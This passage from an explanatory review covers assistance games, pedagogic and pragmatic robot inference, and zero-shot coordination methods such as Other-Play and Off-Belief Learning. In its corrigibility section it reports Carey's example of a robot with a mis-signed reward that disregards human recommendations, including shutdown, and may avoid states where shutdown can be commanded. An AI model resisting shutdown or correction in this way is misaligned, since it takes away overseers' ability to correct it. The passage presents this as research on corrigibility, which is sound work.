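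Adding levels of reasoning does not select a convention if the literal human treats all signals alike. When the buttons have no effect except as signals, the literal human ignores the robot and so has no reason to prefer either button. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that an action which is equally likely under two goals gives the literal robot no information about which one the human has. The robot therefore responds to both buttons in the same way, the pedagogic human gains nothing by choosing carefully, and every further level repeats the last, as happened with the all-ones table in cooperative inference. A computer program still has to break the tie, and if it does so by accident, it may end up with either code.

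### Private codes

Researchers often train cooperative programs by *self-play*, in which a program practises with copies of itself. The copies are rewarded for sharing a convention, whether or not anyone else would understand it. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) give the example of robots that learn to avoid collisions by swerving. Each training run settles on left or right at random, so robots from different runs crash half the time.

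Hu and colleagues measured the problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players give hints about colour or rank and try to play the cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Programs trained by self-play averaged 23.97 points with their usual partner but only 2.52 with partners from other runs of the same algorithm. In one mismatched pair, a program hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play its second.

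A robot trained with a simulated human who learns alongside it runs the same risk. The two can reach a perfect score using signals that no real user would send. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their Minecraft assistant with a fixed model of the human, so the pair could not invent such a code.

### Training for unfamiliar partners

*Zero-shot coordination* means working with a new partner without any practice together. Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed for this, changes the objective of self-play to

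$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big],$$

where $\phi$ is a random relabelling of the game that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged. A policy scores well only if it still works when the partner has relabelled things differently.

"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination gives an example in which two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. They receive a reward only if they choose the same lever. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play always settles on a lever with a reward of 1, but players trained separately choose the same one only one time in nine, so their average reward is about 0.11. Other-Play chooses the lever with a reward of 0.9, because it is the only one with that reward and players can identify it however the levers are labelled.

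In Hanabi, the relabellings swap the colours of the cards. Other-Play raised the average score with partners from other runs from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the programs were also trained to predict which cards were playable. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play program and one with a self-play program. They averaged 15.75 points with Other-Play and 9.15 with self-play. Other-Play did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three. The self-play program in this test averaged 20.99 with partners from other runs, so programs that play well with each other may still be hard for people to understand.

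Treutlein and colleagues proved that Other-Play can leave a tie between incompatible policies. A shared tie-breaking rule would solve this, but the designers would have to agree on the rule, and Other-Play was meant to avoid such arbitrary agreements. The button game has such a tie. Swapping the two buttons leaves the game unchanged, so every code earns 1/2 under the Other-Play objective. Other-Play therefore cannot establish that blue means blue, although it can stop a robot from relying on a private code.

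Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, start from literal meaning instead. Their first-level player interprets its partner's past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random, so it learns only what the actions directly reveal, but it expects sensible play from then on. They tested this in a game where Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A right guess scores 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light at no penalty, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal. Self-play pairs used the light, and when Hu and colleagues mixed players from different runs, about half the pairs scored 10 and the rest lost 10. Off-belief players removed the barrier and scored 5 with any partner. Ordinary level-by-level reasoning from a random player led to arbitrary light codes, as expected when the starting player treats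 all signals alike.

In Hanabi, the first-level program scored about 20.9 both with its own partner and with partners from other training runs. Adding three more levels, each of which interprets actions as if the level below had chosen them, raised the score with partners from other runs to 23.76. When the partner was a program that imitated human players, the score rose from 13.56 at the first level to 16.76 at the fourth, while Other-Play scored 8.55.

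*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) distinguishes methods like these, which avoid arbitrary conventions, from methods that train a program with many different partners. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) say in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* that variety among partners often isn't enough. They create variations of the game by blocking some of its states, and report good results with human partners. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) come closest to Schelling's idea in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*. They train programs to attend to the same conspicuous objects, and find that this improves coordination with unfamiliar partners.

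General-purpose language models now do better than these specialised methods in several games. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave models the rules of a game and two hours to write and test a program that would play well with strangers. In one cooking game, where players must form a convention as they go, self-play programs averaged 145 points with their own partner and −81 with partners from other runs. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 174 and 172. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge the models share from their training may help. If so, this knowledge is a source of focal points, and some of them may be ones that people share, since much of the training text comes from people.

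### How people arrive at a convention

People often learn a convention before they need it. Hanabi players on one popular website publish and teach a system of them. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) compares how often these players' cards failed with how often they would fail if hints had only their literal meaning. Sometimes a player receives a colour hint about one card and immediately plays another card that no hint has touched. Given only the hint's literal meaning, such a play has a 69.6% chance of failing, but only 5.7% of them failed. The pattern matches the *finesse*, a convention these players teach, in which someone hints at one card to make a partner play another. Off-belief programs seldom made this play even at the fifth level, and depth of reasoning alone did not explain the difference.

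A robot can be taught such a system too. Chirra and colleagues paired programs with a bot that follows the players' basic conventions. The earlier methods scored less than 6, while Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.87 without instructions and 20.25 when the model had a written description of the conventions. These tests used bots rather than people.

Other conventions develop through repeated interaction. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a Collaborative Process*, had one person describe abstract figures so that a partner could put them in order. Over six rounds with the same figures, the descriptions shrank from about 41 words per figure to 8, as pairs settled on short names that both understood. *Off-Belief Learning* states that its method lacks this ability to introduce conventions during play.

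In the button game, partners could form a convention by trial and error. If both can see when they have failed, and each then tosses a coin to choose a code again, they make one mistake on average before they agree. In an assistance game, the human knows at once that the robot has brought the wrong object, but the robot may not. If the robot keeps its code, she can infer it from a single response and switch to it, so they make half a mistake on average. If both switch after a failure, their codes still don't match.

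### Wrong code or wrong depth

A robot can misread the human even when they share a code. When a literal human starts her soup with bread, a pragmatic robot infers that she wants a sandwich. Both associate tomatoes with soup, but the robot wrongly expects her to teach, so it should assume one less level of reasoning. But in the button example, changing the depth of reasoning does not help players who hold opposite codes, because each code is already a fixed point.

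An experiment by Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, lets us compare the two failures. In each training run, they trained a series of programs in which each level learns to play with the level below, and the lowest level plays at random. A level-5 program is therefore adapted to a level-4 partner from its own run. They trained the levels one at a time in some runs and all together in others.

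| Partner of the level-5 program | Levels trained in turn | Levels trained together |
|---|---|---|
| Level 4, same run | 22.77 | 23.47 |
| Level 4, different run | 17.04 | 23.16 |
| Level 5, same run | 16.97 | 22.29 |
| Level 5, different run | 17.17 | 22.14 |

When the levels trained in turn, a partner at the right level with unfamiliar conventions lowered the score by about six points, and so did a partner from the same run at the wrong level. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell which mismatch had caused the drop.

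Training the levels together reduced the loss from unfamiliar conventions to 0.3 points, probably because each program's partner was still changing, so the program could not rely on the partner's quirks. The loss from a partner at the wrong level fell too, but only to 1.2 points.

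## Goals that a literal robot cannot learn in one step

A literal robot can misread a literal human even if it predicts her behaviour perfectly. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that a single action can leave such a robot unsure of her goal, however rational she is. They also found a class of assistance games in which a pragmatic robot can learn everything it needs to know from one action. Lazarski (2026) presented an earlier version of both results in *One Step to Alignment*, a Princeton senior thesis.

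### Two blocks left to place

A human and a robot are building a shape out of four blocks, like a Tetris piece. Only the human knows which of two shapes she wants. The first two blocks are already stacked, which suits both shapes. Each player has one block left and can put it at the side of the stack or on top. The human goes first, and the robot sees her move.

Goal A needs both remaining blocks at the side. Goal B needs one at the side and one on top, and it doesn't matter who places which. Each correct placement earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1, so the totals are

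$$R_A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows are the human's move (side, then top) and the columns are the robot's, in the same order.

If the human starts on top, the robot should put its own block at the side, which is the better place under either goal. If she starts at the side, the robot needs to know her goal, because it should copy her for A but put its block on top for B.

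### The inference ceiling

Suppose that the human is literal and makes no mistakes. If she wants A, she always starts at the side. If she wants B, both starts are equally good, so she starts at the side half the time. A literal robot that gave A a probability of $b$ beforehand and then sees her start at the side has the belief

$$\frac{1 \times b}{1 \times b + \frac12 (1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an *inference ceiling*. A human who makes mistakes cannot raise the robot's belief any higher. Starting on top would lose 2 points for a human who wants A, so at $\beta = 1$ she starts at the side 88% of the time. With a prior of 0.25, seeing her start at the side raises the robot's belief in A to 0.37, compared with 0.40 for a human who never errs.

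If the robot assigns probability $p$ to A, placing its block at the side earns $2p$ on average and placing it on top earns $2(1-p)$. The robot therefore copies the human only if $p$ is above one half, which requires a prior above one third.

| Prior belief in A | Highest belief after a side move | Where the literal robot puts its block |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | On top |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | On top |
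| 0.25 | 0.40 | On top |
| 0.33 | 0.50 | No preference |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | At the side |

With a prior of 0.25, a human who wants A does the only sensible thing and the robot builds B.

The same calculation works for any two goals. If $k$ actions are best for the true goal, $m$ are best for the other goal, and she takes an action that is best for both, a literal robot's belief in the true goal tends to

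$$\frac{m\,b}{m\,b + k\,(1-b)}$$

as she becomes perfectly rational. In other words, her action multiplies the odds by $m/k$. In the block game it doubles them, from 1 to 3 up to 2 to 3. A second action of the same kind would bring them to 4 to 3, and the robot would then favour A. The ceiling is thus a limit on what one action can convey, and a literal robot might get past it in a longer game. Here the human has no blocks left and the robot's next move completes the shape.

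The ceiling also depends on how the designer counts actions. If the designer lists two equivalent ways of placing a block at the side, two actions are best for A and three for B. The ceiling for a prior of 0.25 then drops from 0.40 to 0.33. If the designer instead lists two equivalent ways of placing a block on top, the ceiling rises to 0.50.

An experiment with human participants supports Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's decision to merge equivalent actions. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose between equally short routes around an obstacle. With one route on each side, 47.5% went left. Another 37 people had two extra routes on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of this second group would go left, while a model that groups similar routes predicted no change. In the experiment, 41% went left, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann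 prediction but not from the grouping model's.

### A narrow sense of "corrigible"

A human who understands the literal robot cannot get A built either if the prior is below one third. If she starts at the side, the robot puts its block on top, and if she starts on top, it puts its block at the side. Either way, they build B and she earns 0. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the robot's behaviour incorrigible because no action she can take corrects its mistaken expectation in time. They call a robot *one-step corrigible* if a single action by a rational human can correct it, whatever it believed before.

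The word "corrigible" usually covers much more than changing one's mind about what the human wants, as the robot in the block game does. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible system as one that at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and doesn't deceive or manipulate them. Such a system also tends to repair its safety measures or report that they have broken, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it builds new systems. The block game doesn't test for any of this, because it has no off switch, nothing to repair, and nobody trying to change the robot.

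The two senses differ when the robot has the wrong reward function. Soares and colleagues warn that a system uncertain about its objective may still resist correction if its programmers made a mistake in how it is supposed to learn that objective. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs games of this kind. In one, a robot learns what a human wants from her recommendations, but has a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. A robot with the error expects a large gain from an action that loses 50 points half the time, and it takes that action whatever she recommends, including shutdown. The loss therefore occurs in 5% of games and lowers the expected reward by 2.5 points. The human can never earn more than 2 points, so every policy available to her has a negative expected reward.

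Hard-coding the robot to obey the shutdown command restores an expected reward of 0.9. But Carey adds that a faulty robot may avoid the states where the human can give it.

A sign error would make the pragmatic robot fail in the block game too. Suppose its programmer reverses the signs in $R_A$, so that the robot thinks A needs both blocks on top. The human then has no move that will get shape A built, because the robot expects someone who wants A to start on top. If she starts at the side, the robot confidently concludes that she wants B and builds B. If she starts on top, it becomes certain that she wants A but adds its own block on top, which loses 2 points.

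### How the side move comes to mean A

The pragmatic robot with the correct rewards exceeds the ceiling by modelling the human as anticipating a literal robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac label the literal human H0, the literal robot R1, the pedagogic human H2 and the pragmatic robot R3. They use separate rationality parameters for the human, $\beta^H$, and for R1, $\beta^R$, because R1 chooses its own action by a Boltzmann rule. R1 therefore sometimes takes an action that is suboptimal given its belief. H2 accounts for these mistakes when she calculates the value of her actions, while R3 always takes the best action.

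R1 exists only in the reasoning of the other two, but the result depends on its mistakes. Take a prior of 0.25 and $\beta^R = 1$, and let R1's beliefs be those for a perfectly rational H0. After a side move, R1's belief in A is 0.4. It values the side at 0.8 and the top at 1.2, so it copies her with probability

$$x = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.4}} \approx 0.40.$$

After a top move, R1 is certain that she wants B. It values the side at 2 and the top at 0, so it copies her with probability $y = 1/(1+e^2) \approx 0.12$. H2 can now work out what each start is worth:

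| | Start at the side | Start on top |
|---|---|---|
| She wants A | $2x = 0.80$ | $-2y = -0.24$ |
| She wants B | $2(1-x) = 1.20$ | $2(1-y) = 1.76$ |

If H2 wants A, starting at the side gives R1 a chance to build it by mistake. Unlike the literal human, she has a reason to start on top if she wants B, because R1 is then more likely to respond correctly. As $\beta^H$ grows, H2 therefore always starts at the side for A and on top for B, so R3 can be certain that a side move means A.

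The table below gives both robots' belief in A after a side move, again with a prior of 0.25. $\beta^R$ is 1 for R3, and R1's belief stays at the ceiling.

| Human's $\beta^H$ | Literal robot (R1) | Pragmatic robot (R3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

The same code emerges for any prior strictly between 0 and 1 and any positive $\beta^R$. R1 always has a little more reason to copy a side move than a top move, because only the side move leaves A possible. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare the code to a focal point. Here, though, the rewards also favour it, because under the opposite code someone who wanted A would start on top, and the pair could then earn no more than 0.

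If the prior is above one third, a pedagogic human can make herself understood even to a literal robot that makes no mistakes. The robot puts its block at the side whichever way she starts, which is right as long as she starts on top whenever she wants B. If the prior is below one third, the robot also has to change how it interprets her.

### When one round of reasoning is enough

To say which other games work like this, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac define the *pedagogic leverage map*. For each goal $\theta$, let $\mathcal{A}^*(\theta)$ be the set of actions that H2 considers best. The map is

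$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \begin{cases} \mathcal{A}^*(\theta) & \text{if no action in it is also best for another goal,} \\ \emptyset & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the block game, $\mathcal{L}(A)$ contains only the side move and $\mathcal{L}(B)$ contains only the top move. In the game with a blue and a red button, the map is empty, because H2 has no preference between the buttons.

A signal can be clear and still lose points. *Zero-cost pedagogy* means that every action in the map is as good as any other start would be if the robot already knew the goal. Formally, for every goal $\theta$ and every action $a^H$ in $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$,

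$$\max_{a^R} Q^O(s, a^H, a^R; \theta) = V^O(s; \theta).$$

$Q^O$ is what the pair earns after these two actions if the robot knows the goal, and $V^O$ is the most they can earn from state $s$ with that knowledge. The block game meets this condition, since both signals can still lead to the full 2 points. The staples game does not, because the human has to give up a little reward on her turn to guide the robot.

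In the limit where $\beta^H$ and $\beta^R$ both grow without bound, an assistance game is *action-separable* at a given state and belief if every goal has at least one action in the map and all of these signals are free. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that in such a game, H2 and R3 form an optimal pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium in this limit, so the players need no further rounds of reasoning.

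The proof first shows that R3 becomes certain of any goal the human signals. This follows from Bayes' rule, because a perfectly rational H2 takes the signaling action with positive probability if she has that goal and never takes it otherwise.

R3 then does what a robot that had known the goal from the start would do. Since the human gave up no reward to signal the goal, the pair earns $V^O$. In a longer game, they also spend all the remaining turns following the best plan for a robot that knows the goal, because the robot has nothing left to learn.

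No pair of policies can earn more than $V^O$ under any goal, because not knowing the goal never helps the robot. H2 and R3 earn $V^O$ under every goal, so they are team-optimal. They are also best responses to each other, because every team-optimal pair is.

The argument holds however the players found their code. Any code that gives each goal its own free signal would be optimal, and the noisy R1 is one way to reach such a code. In the block game, the table of which moves suit which goals matches the bread and tomatoes table in cooperative inference, with A in place of the sandwich and B in place of soup. Repeated scaling turns that table into the same code, but only in the limit of infinitely many rounds.

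### Searching for free signals

The proof leads to an algorithm called *Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response*. It takes a state, a prior and a finite value of $\beta^R$, and proceeds as follows:

1. Work out how a perfectly rational literal human would act under each goal.
2. For each human action, calculate R1's belief, its noisy response, and the resulting value to H2 under each goal.
3. For each goal, list the actions with the highest value to H2.
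4. Stop and report failure if an action appears on two lists, or if an action on any list would lower what an informed pair could earn.
5. Otherwise, return the lists as the leverage map.

The robot can then use the map to look up the goal that the human's action signals, and carry out the best plan for that goal.

The running time is proportional to $|\Theta| \cdot |A^H| \cdot |A^R|$, the number of goals times the numbers of human and robot actions, which is eight for the block game. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac say this takes about as much computation as solving the game when the robot knows the goal. The algorithm needs the values $Q^O$, so a longer game still requires this ordinary planning for each goal, but the algorithm avoids solving the much harder POMDP.

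If the algorithm returns failure, it provides no alternative to the map, and one round of pragmatic-pedagogic reasoning may then be suboptimal. A successful result applies only to the state and belief the algorithm was run on.

### What happens without the mistakes

The algorithm needs a finite $\beta^R$ because the signal can disappear if R1 makes no mistakes. With a prior of 0.25, a flawless R1 always puts its block on top after a side move and at the side after a top move. Someone who wants A then earns 0 and someone who wants B earns 2, whichever move she starts with, so H2 has no reason to prefer either move. If she chooses between them with equal probability, a side move leaves R3's belief in A at 0.25, which is lower than the ceiling.

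The literal human and this flawless literal robot are already best responding to each other, so neither has a reason to change strategy, even though they earn 1.5 on average, compared with 2 for the pair in the theorem. In the tray game, the pedagogic human could improve on her literal behaviour without such noise because the robot moved the tray a little for every change in its belief. Here the robot can put its block in only two places, and after a side move it chooses the top whether its belief in A is 0.25 or 0.40.

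A small chance of error breaks the tie, but only weakly. Let $\kappa$ be the amount by which R1 prefers the top after a side move:

$$\kappa = 2(1-p) - 2p = \frac{2(1-3b)}{1+b},$$

where $p$ is the inference ceiling. If the prior is below one third and $\beta^R$ is large, R1 copies a side move with probability of about $e^{-\kappa \beta^R}$. H2's preference for the correct signal is then worth only about $2e^{-\kappa\beta^R}$ points, and $\beta^H$ has to grow faster than $e^{\kappa\beta^R}$ for her to follow it reliably.

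With a prior of 0.25, $\kappa$ is 0.4. The table gives the smallest $\beta^H$ at which a side move by H2 raises R3's belief in A to 0.95.

| R1's $\beta^R$ | H2's preference for the top if she wants B, in points | $\beta^H$ needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 7 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 17 |
| 10 | 0.036 | 112 |
| 20 | 0.0007 | 6,000 |

A more mistaken prior makes this worse. If the robot gives A a probability of 0.01, $\kappa$ is 1.92, and H2 would need a $\beta^H$ of about 170,000 even at $\beta^R = 5$. The theorem still holds because a perfectly rational human acts on any advantage, however small, but a real person would hardly notice a difference of 0.0007 points.

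Too much noise in R1 also weakens the signal. If R1 acts almost at random, someone who wants B gains little by starting on top, and $\beta^H$ has to grow faster than $1/\beta^R$. With a prior of 0.25, her preference for the top is strongest when $\beta^R$ is about 1.5. If the prior is one third or more, making R1 more rational does not cause the exponential problem.

These demands come from the assumption that she expects a literal robot. If she instead expects R3, perhaps because she has worked with it before, the correct signal is worth 2 points more than the wrong one under either goal. With a prior of 0.25, a $\beta^H$ of about 2 is then enough to raise the robot's belief to 0.95. So the code is easy to use once both players expect it, but hard to reach by reasoning level by level. People might also reach it in a simpler way, such as by noticing that a block on top suits only B. Lazarski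 and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that there may be other ways to reach the same solution.

### More goals than moves

In an action-separable game, every goal needs its own action, so there can be no more goals than actions. Suppose the block game has a third goal C, with both remaining blocks on top, and all three goals are equally likely. Someone who wants A still starts at the side, and someone who wants C starts on top. If H2 wants B, she has no preference between these two starts, by symmetry. The best actions for B therefore overlap with those for both A and C, so the whole map is empty.

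After a side move, R3's belief in A is 2/3, the same as R1's. Both robots succeed when the goal is A or C and always fail when it is B, so they average 4/3 points. No pair of policies could do better, because two moves cannot distinguish three goals.

When one action is best for several goals, it can only narrow down the possible goals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this *split leverage* and leave it to future work, along with a multi-step version of their algorithm. Most practical problems probably need the multi-step version. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game, for example, has far more goals than a single action could tell apart.

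Lazarski and Fernández Fisac checked their results by simulating the two-goal block game and calculating each robot's belief for different priors and values of $\beta^H$ and $\beta^R$. The curves follow the formulas, as expected, because the simulated human chooses by the same equations that R3 uses to interpret her. No people took part, so the simulation cannot show whether someone who wants B would think to start on top. If she starts at the side instead, as a literal human does half the time, R3 will be certain that she wants A.

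## Which mistake costs more: missing a lesson or imagining one

A robot can be wrong in two ways about whether its user is teaching. A literal robot misses the lesson when a pedagogic human gives one, and a pragmatic robot infers a lesson that isn't there when a literal human is only doing the task. Milli and Dragan concluded that a literal robot is the safer choice "regardless of the task" when the designer doesn't know how people will behave.

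### The ranking and its proof

Let $U(H, R)$ be the expected payoff that a human policy $H$ and a robot policy $R$ earn together. In Milli and Dragan's numbering, 0 marks the literal player and 1 marks the pedagogic human or the pragmatic robot. From lowest to highest, their theorem ranks the four pairs like this:

$$U(H_0, R_1) \;\le\; U(H_0, R_0) \;\le\; U(H_1, R_0) \;\le\; U(H_1, R_1).$$

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

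- $U(H_0, R_1) \le U(H_0, R_0)$, because $R_0$ is the robot's best response to $H_0$.
- $U(H_0, R_0) \le U(H_1, R_0)$, because $H_1$ does at least as well with $R_0$ as $H_0$ does.
- $U(H_1, R_0) \le U(H_1, R_1)$, because $R_1$ is the robot's best response to $H_1$.

It follows that $U(H_1, R_0) \ge U(H_0, R_1)$, so a literal robot with a teacher earns at least as much as a pragmatic robot with someone who isn't teaching. Milli and Dragan write that the second pair "always" does worse, but the proof doesn't rule out ties.

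The proof doesn't involve goals or beliefs, so it applies to any game with a shared payoff. It also applies to any two neighbouring levels of reasoning, as long as each level responds to the one below in the same way.

### What the proof assumes

The human and the robot must share one payoff, $U$, and it must mean the same thing at every step. Milli and Dragan allow $U$ to be either the reward or the accuracy of the robot's inference. Problems arise if the human teaches to maximize one and the designer measures the other. The demonstrator who valued the observer's belief for its own sake would make two sidesteps, losing half a point on each, even if the observer was never going to act. Measured in task reward, she would then score one point less than if she had behaved literally.

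The robot must also find its best response, which requires the right prior over goals and the right model of each human. Carey's robot with a sign error in its reward function fails this condition because it maximises something other than $U$. The simulated robot arms of Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also fail it, since they had no model of their teacher. With 100 demonstrations per goal, their pragmatic learner correctly inferred 61% of a naive teacher's goals, while their literal learner inferred only 50% of a pedagogical teacher's, which reverses the theorem's order. With 1,000 demonstrations per goal, the results matched the theorem's order, at 80% for the literal learner with the pedagogical teacher and 76% for the pragmatic learner with the naive teacher.

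Milli and Dragan require only that the human's teaching leave the pair no worse off than if she had ignored the robot. She need not be rational. This seems to be the mildest condition, but the teacher from cooperative inference, whom they give as an example of $H_1$, can fail to meet it.

In this example, a human is equally likely to want soup or a sandwich. A literal human who wants a sandwich picks up bread 90% of the time, and meat and tomatoes 5% each. One who wants soup picks up tomatoes 90% of the time, and bread and meat 5% each. A literal robot that guesses the likelier dish, and tosses a coin after meat, is right 92.5% of the time. Now the human instead chooses each ingredient in proportion to how strongly it would make this robot believe in her dish. If she wants a sandwich, the robot would assign that dish a probability of 0.95 after bread, 0.5 after meat and 0.05 after tomatoes.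 She therefore picks up meat a third of the time, although it doesn't help the robot distinguish the dishes, and the robot is right only 80% of the time.

A pragmatic robot would name the same dish as the literal one after every ingredient, so it is also right 92.5% of the time with a literal human. In this kitchen, the robot loses no accuracy by imagining a lesson, and the pair ranked last beats the pair ranked second. With a more selective teacher, at $\alpha = 5$, the literal robot is right 98% of the time, which puts the second-ranked pair back ahead.

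A real teacher also has to know what kind of learner she has. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter (2025) had 150 people teach a virtual robot to solve a puzzle game. They taught better when they got feedback comparing their intentions with how the robot learned than when they got feedback only on its performance, or none at all. People's unaided lessons evidently teach a robot less than they could, but that doesn't make them worse than no lesson.

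Teachers can overestimate the learner as well. In *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024) simulated a speaker who identifies one picture among five by its colour, its shape or both. The speaker is penalised for each word, so one who expects a pragmatic listener, who infers what is left unsaid, uses fewer words. A literal listener chose the right picture 85.5% of the time when the speaker expected a literal listener, but 80.5% when the speaker expected a pragmatic one.

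The pragmatic listener also did worse with the terser speaker, falling from 85.6% to 81.2%, because it had learned its vocabulary imperfectly and the extra words had helped. The payoff in this game depends on saving words as well as on accuracy. But the drop illustrates a limit of the theorem, which covers only a human who adapts to the robot she is working with, not to a cleverer one.

### The grass game

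Even when every condition holds, a designer can't use the ranking alone to choose a robot, because comparing $U(H_1, R_0)$ with $U(H_0, R_1)$ changes the human as well as the robot, and the designer can change only the robot. By the definition of a best response, the pragmatic robot is better if the user teaches and the literal robot is better if she doesn't. The designer therefore also needs to know how bad each mistake is and how often it will happen.

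In the grass example, the human walks to her goal over grass or pavement while the robot watches, and then the robot makes its own trip. The robot gains 1 by crossing the grass if that is allowed, loses $c$ by crossing it if that is forbidden, and gets 0 by taking the pavement. As before, crossing the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden.

If she crosses the grass, both robots learn that crossing is allowed. If she takes the pavement, the literal robot's belief that grass is allowed is 1/3 and the pragmatic robot's is 0. The literal robot then expects to earn $\frac13 - \frac23 c$ by crossing, so it crosses if $c$ is below 1/2. In that case it crosses whatever she does, and earns $\frac12 - \frac{c}{2}$ on average with either human. The pragmatic robot crosses only if she did. With a pedagogic human it is always right and earns 1/2 on average. A literal human crosses allowed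 grass only half the time, so with her it earns 1/4.

For $c = 0.25$, the four payoffs are:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Literal human | 0.375 | 0.25 |

These numbers are consistent with the theorem. But the designer chooses within a row, and in each row the wrong robot loses exactly 0.125, so the two mistakes are equally bad.

With other values of $c$, the comparison changes. The expected loss from missing a lesson is $c/2$, because half the time the literal robot walks on grass that a teacher had shown to be forbidden. The expected loss from imagining a lesson is $(1-2c)/4$. The pragmatic robot gives up a gain of 1 in the quarter of cases where a literal human takes the pavement although grass is allowed, but it avoids a loss of $c$ in the half of cases where grass is forbidden.

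Let $M$ be the cost of missing a lesson, $I$ the cost of imagining one, and $p$ the share of users who teach. The pragmatic robot earns more on average when $pM > (1-p)I$, or

$$p > \frac{I}{I + M},$$

which in the grass game comes to $p > 1 - 2c$.

| $c$ | Cost of missing a lesson | Cost of imagining one | Pragmatic robot is better if teachers exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 80% |
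| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 50% |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 20% |

Between $c = 1/4$ and $c = 1/2$, missing a lesson is the worse mistake. Above 1/2, the literal robot also stays off the grass unless she has crossed it, so the two robots behave identically. A robot that knew $p$ but could not tell users apart would do no better than the better of these two, because after seeing her on the pavement it would switch from crossing to not crossing at the same threshold.

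The ranking does support the literal robot's worst case. Whichever human it works with, the literal robot averages at least $U(H_0, R_0)$, while the pragmatic robot may average as little as $U(H_0, R_1)$. A designer who knows nothing about the users and wants the best guaranteed average should therefore build the literal robot, which can fairly be called "safer" in this sense. But the guarantee can mean giving up a larger gain with users who teach. At $c = 0.4$, the literal robot's guaranteed average is 0.05 higher than the pragmatic robot's, but its average with users who teach is 0.20 lower.

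The theorem also puts no limit on the loss from a mismatch, which in general depends on the kind of error. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) showed that small, deliberately constructed biases in human behaviour can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. They also showed that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model.

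### The reply from control

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer Milli and Dragan by using a different measure of success. They argue that pragmatic strategies make the robot "comparatively more responsive to human action cues", whether or not its model of the human is accurate, and that this gives the human more control over the outcome.

The grass game supports their view. When $c$ is below 1/2, no route the human takes will keep the literal robot off the grass. The pragmatic robot follows her example, even if she wasn't trying to set one. The literal robot can't be taught anything in this game, so its payoff is the same with or without a teacher. That doesn't fit Milli and Dragan's suggestion that simpler robots might be better because people could teach them more easily.

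The block game is a harder test. Each player has one block left to place. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot's prior probability for A is $b$, which is correct and below 1/3. Suppose also that the human is literal, so if she wants B, she is equally likely to start at the side or on top.

| She wants | She starts | Points with the literal robot | Points with the pragmatic robot |
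|---|---|---|---|
| A | At the side | 0 | 2 |
| B | At the side | 2 | 0 |
| B | On top | 2 | 2 |

The literal robot always completes B, so it earns

$$2(1-b)$$

on average. The pragmatic robot completes A whenever she starts at the side, so it earns 2 if she wants A and an average of 1 if she wants B:

$$2b + (1-b) = 1 + b.$$

With $b = 0.25$, that is 1.5 for the literal robot and 1.25 for the pragmatic one. With $b = 0.1$, it is 1.8 and 1.1. The literal robot leads by $1 - 3b$ whenever the prior $b$ is below one third, as Milli and Dragan's theorem implies. But the literal robot never completes A, while the pragmatic robot completes A every time she wants it.

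If the human is pedagogic, the pragmatic robot earns the full 2 points and the literal robot still earns $2(1-b)$. By the formula for mixed populations, the pragmatic robot then does better when the share of teachers exceeds $(1-3b)/(1-b)$. This threshold is one third for $b = 0.25$ and 78% for $b = 0.1$, so it rises as the robot becomes more certain that nobody wants A.

### Control she may not know she has

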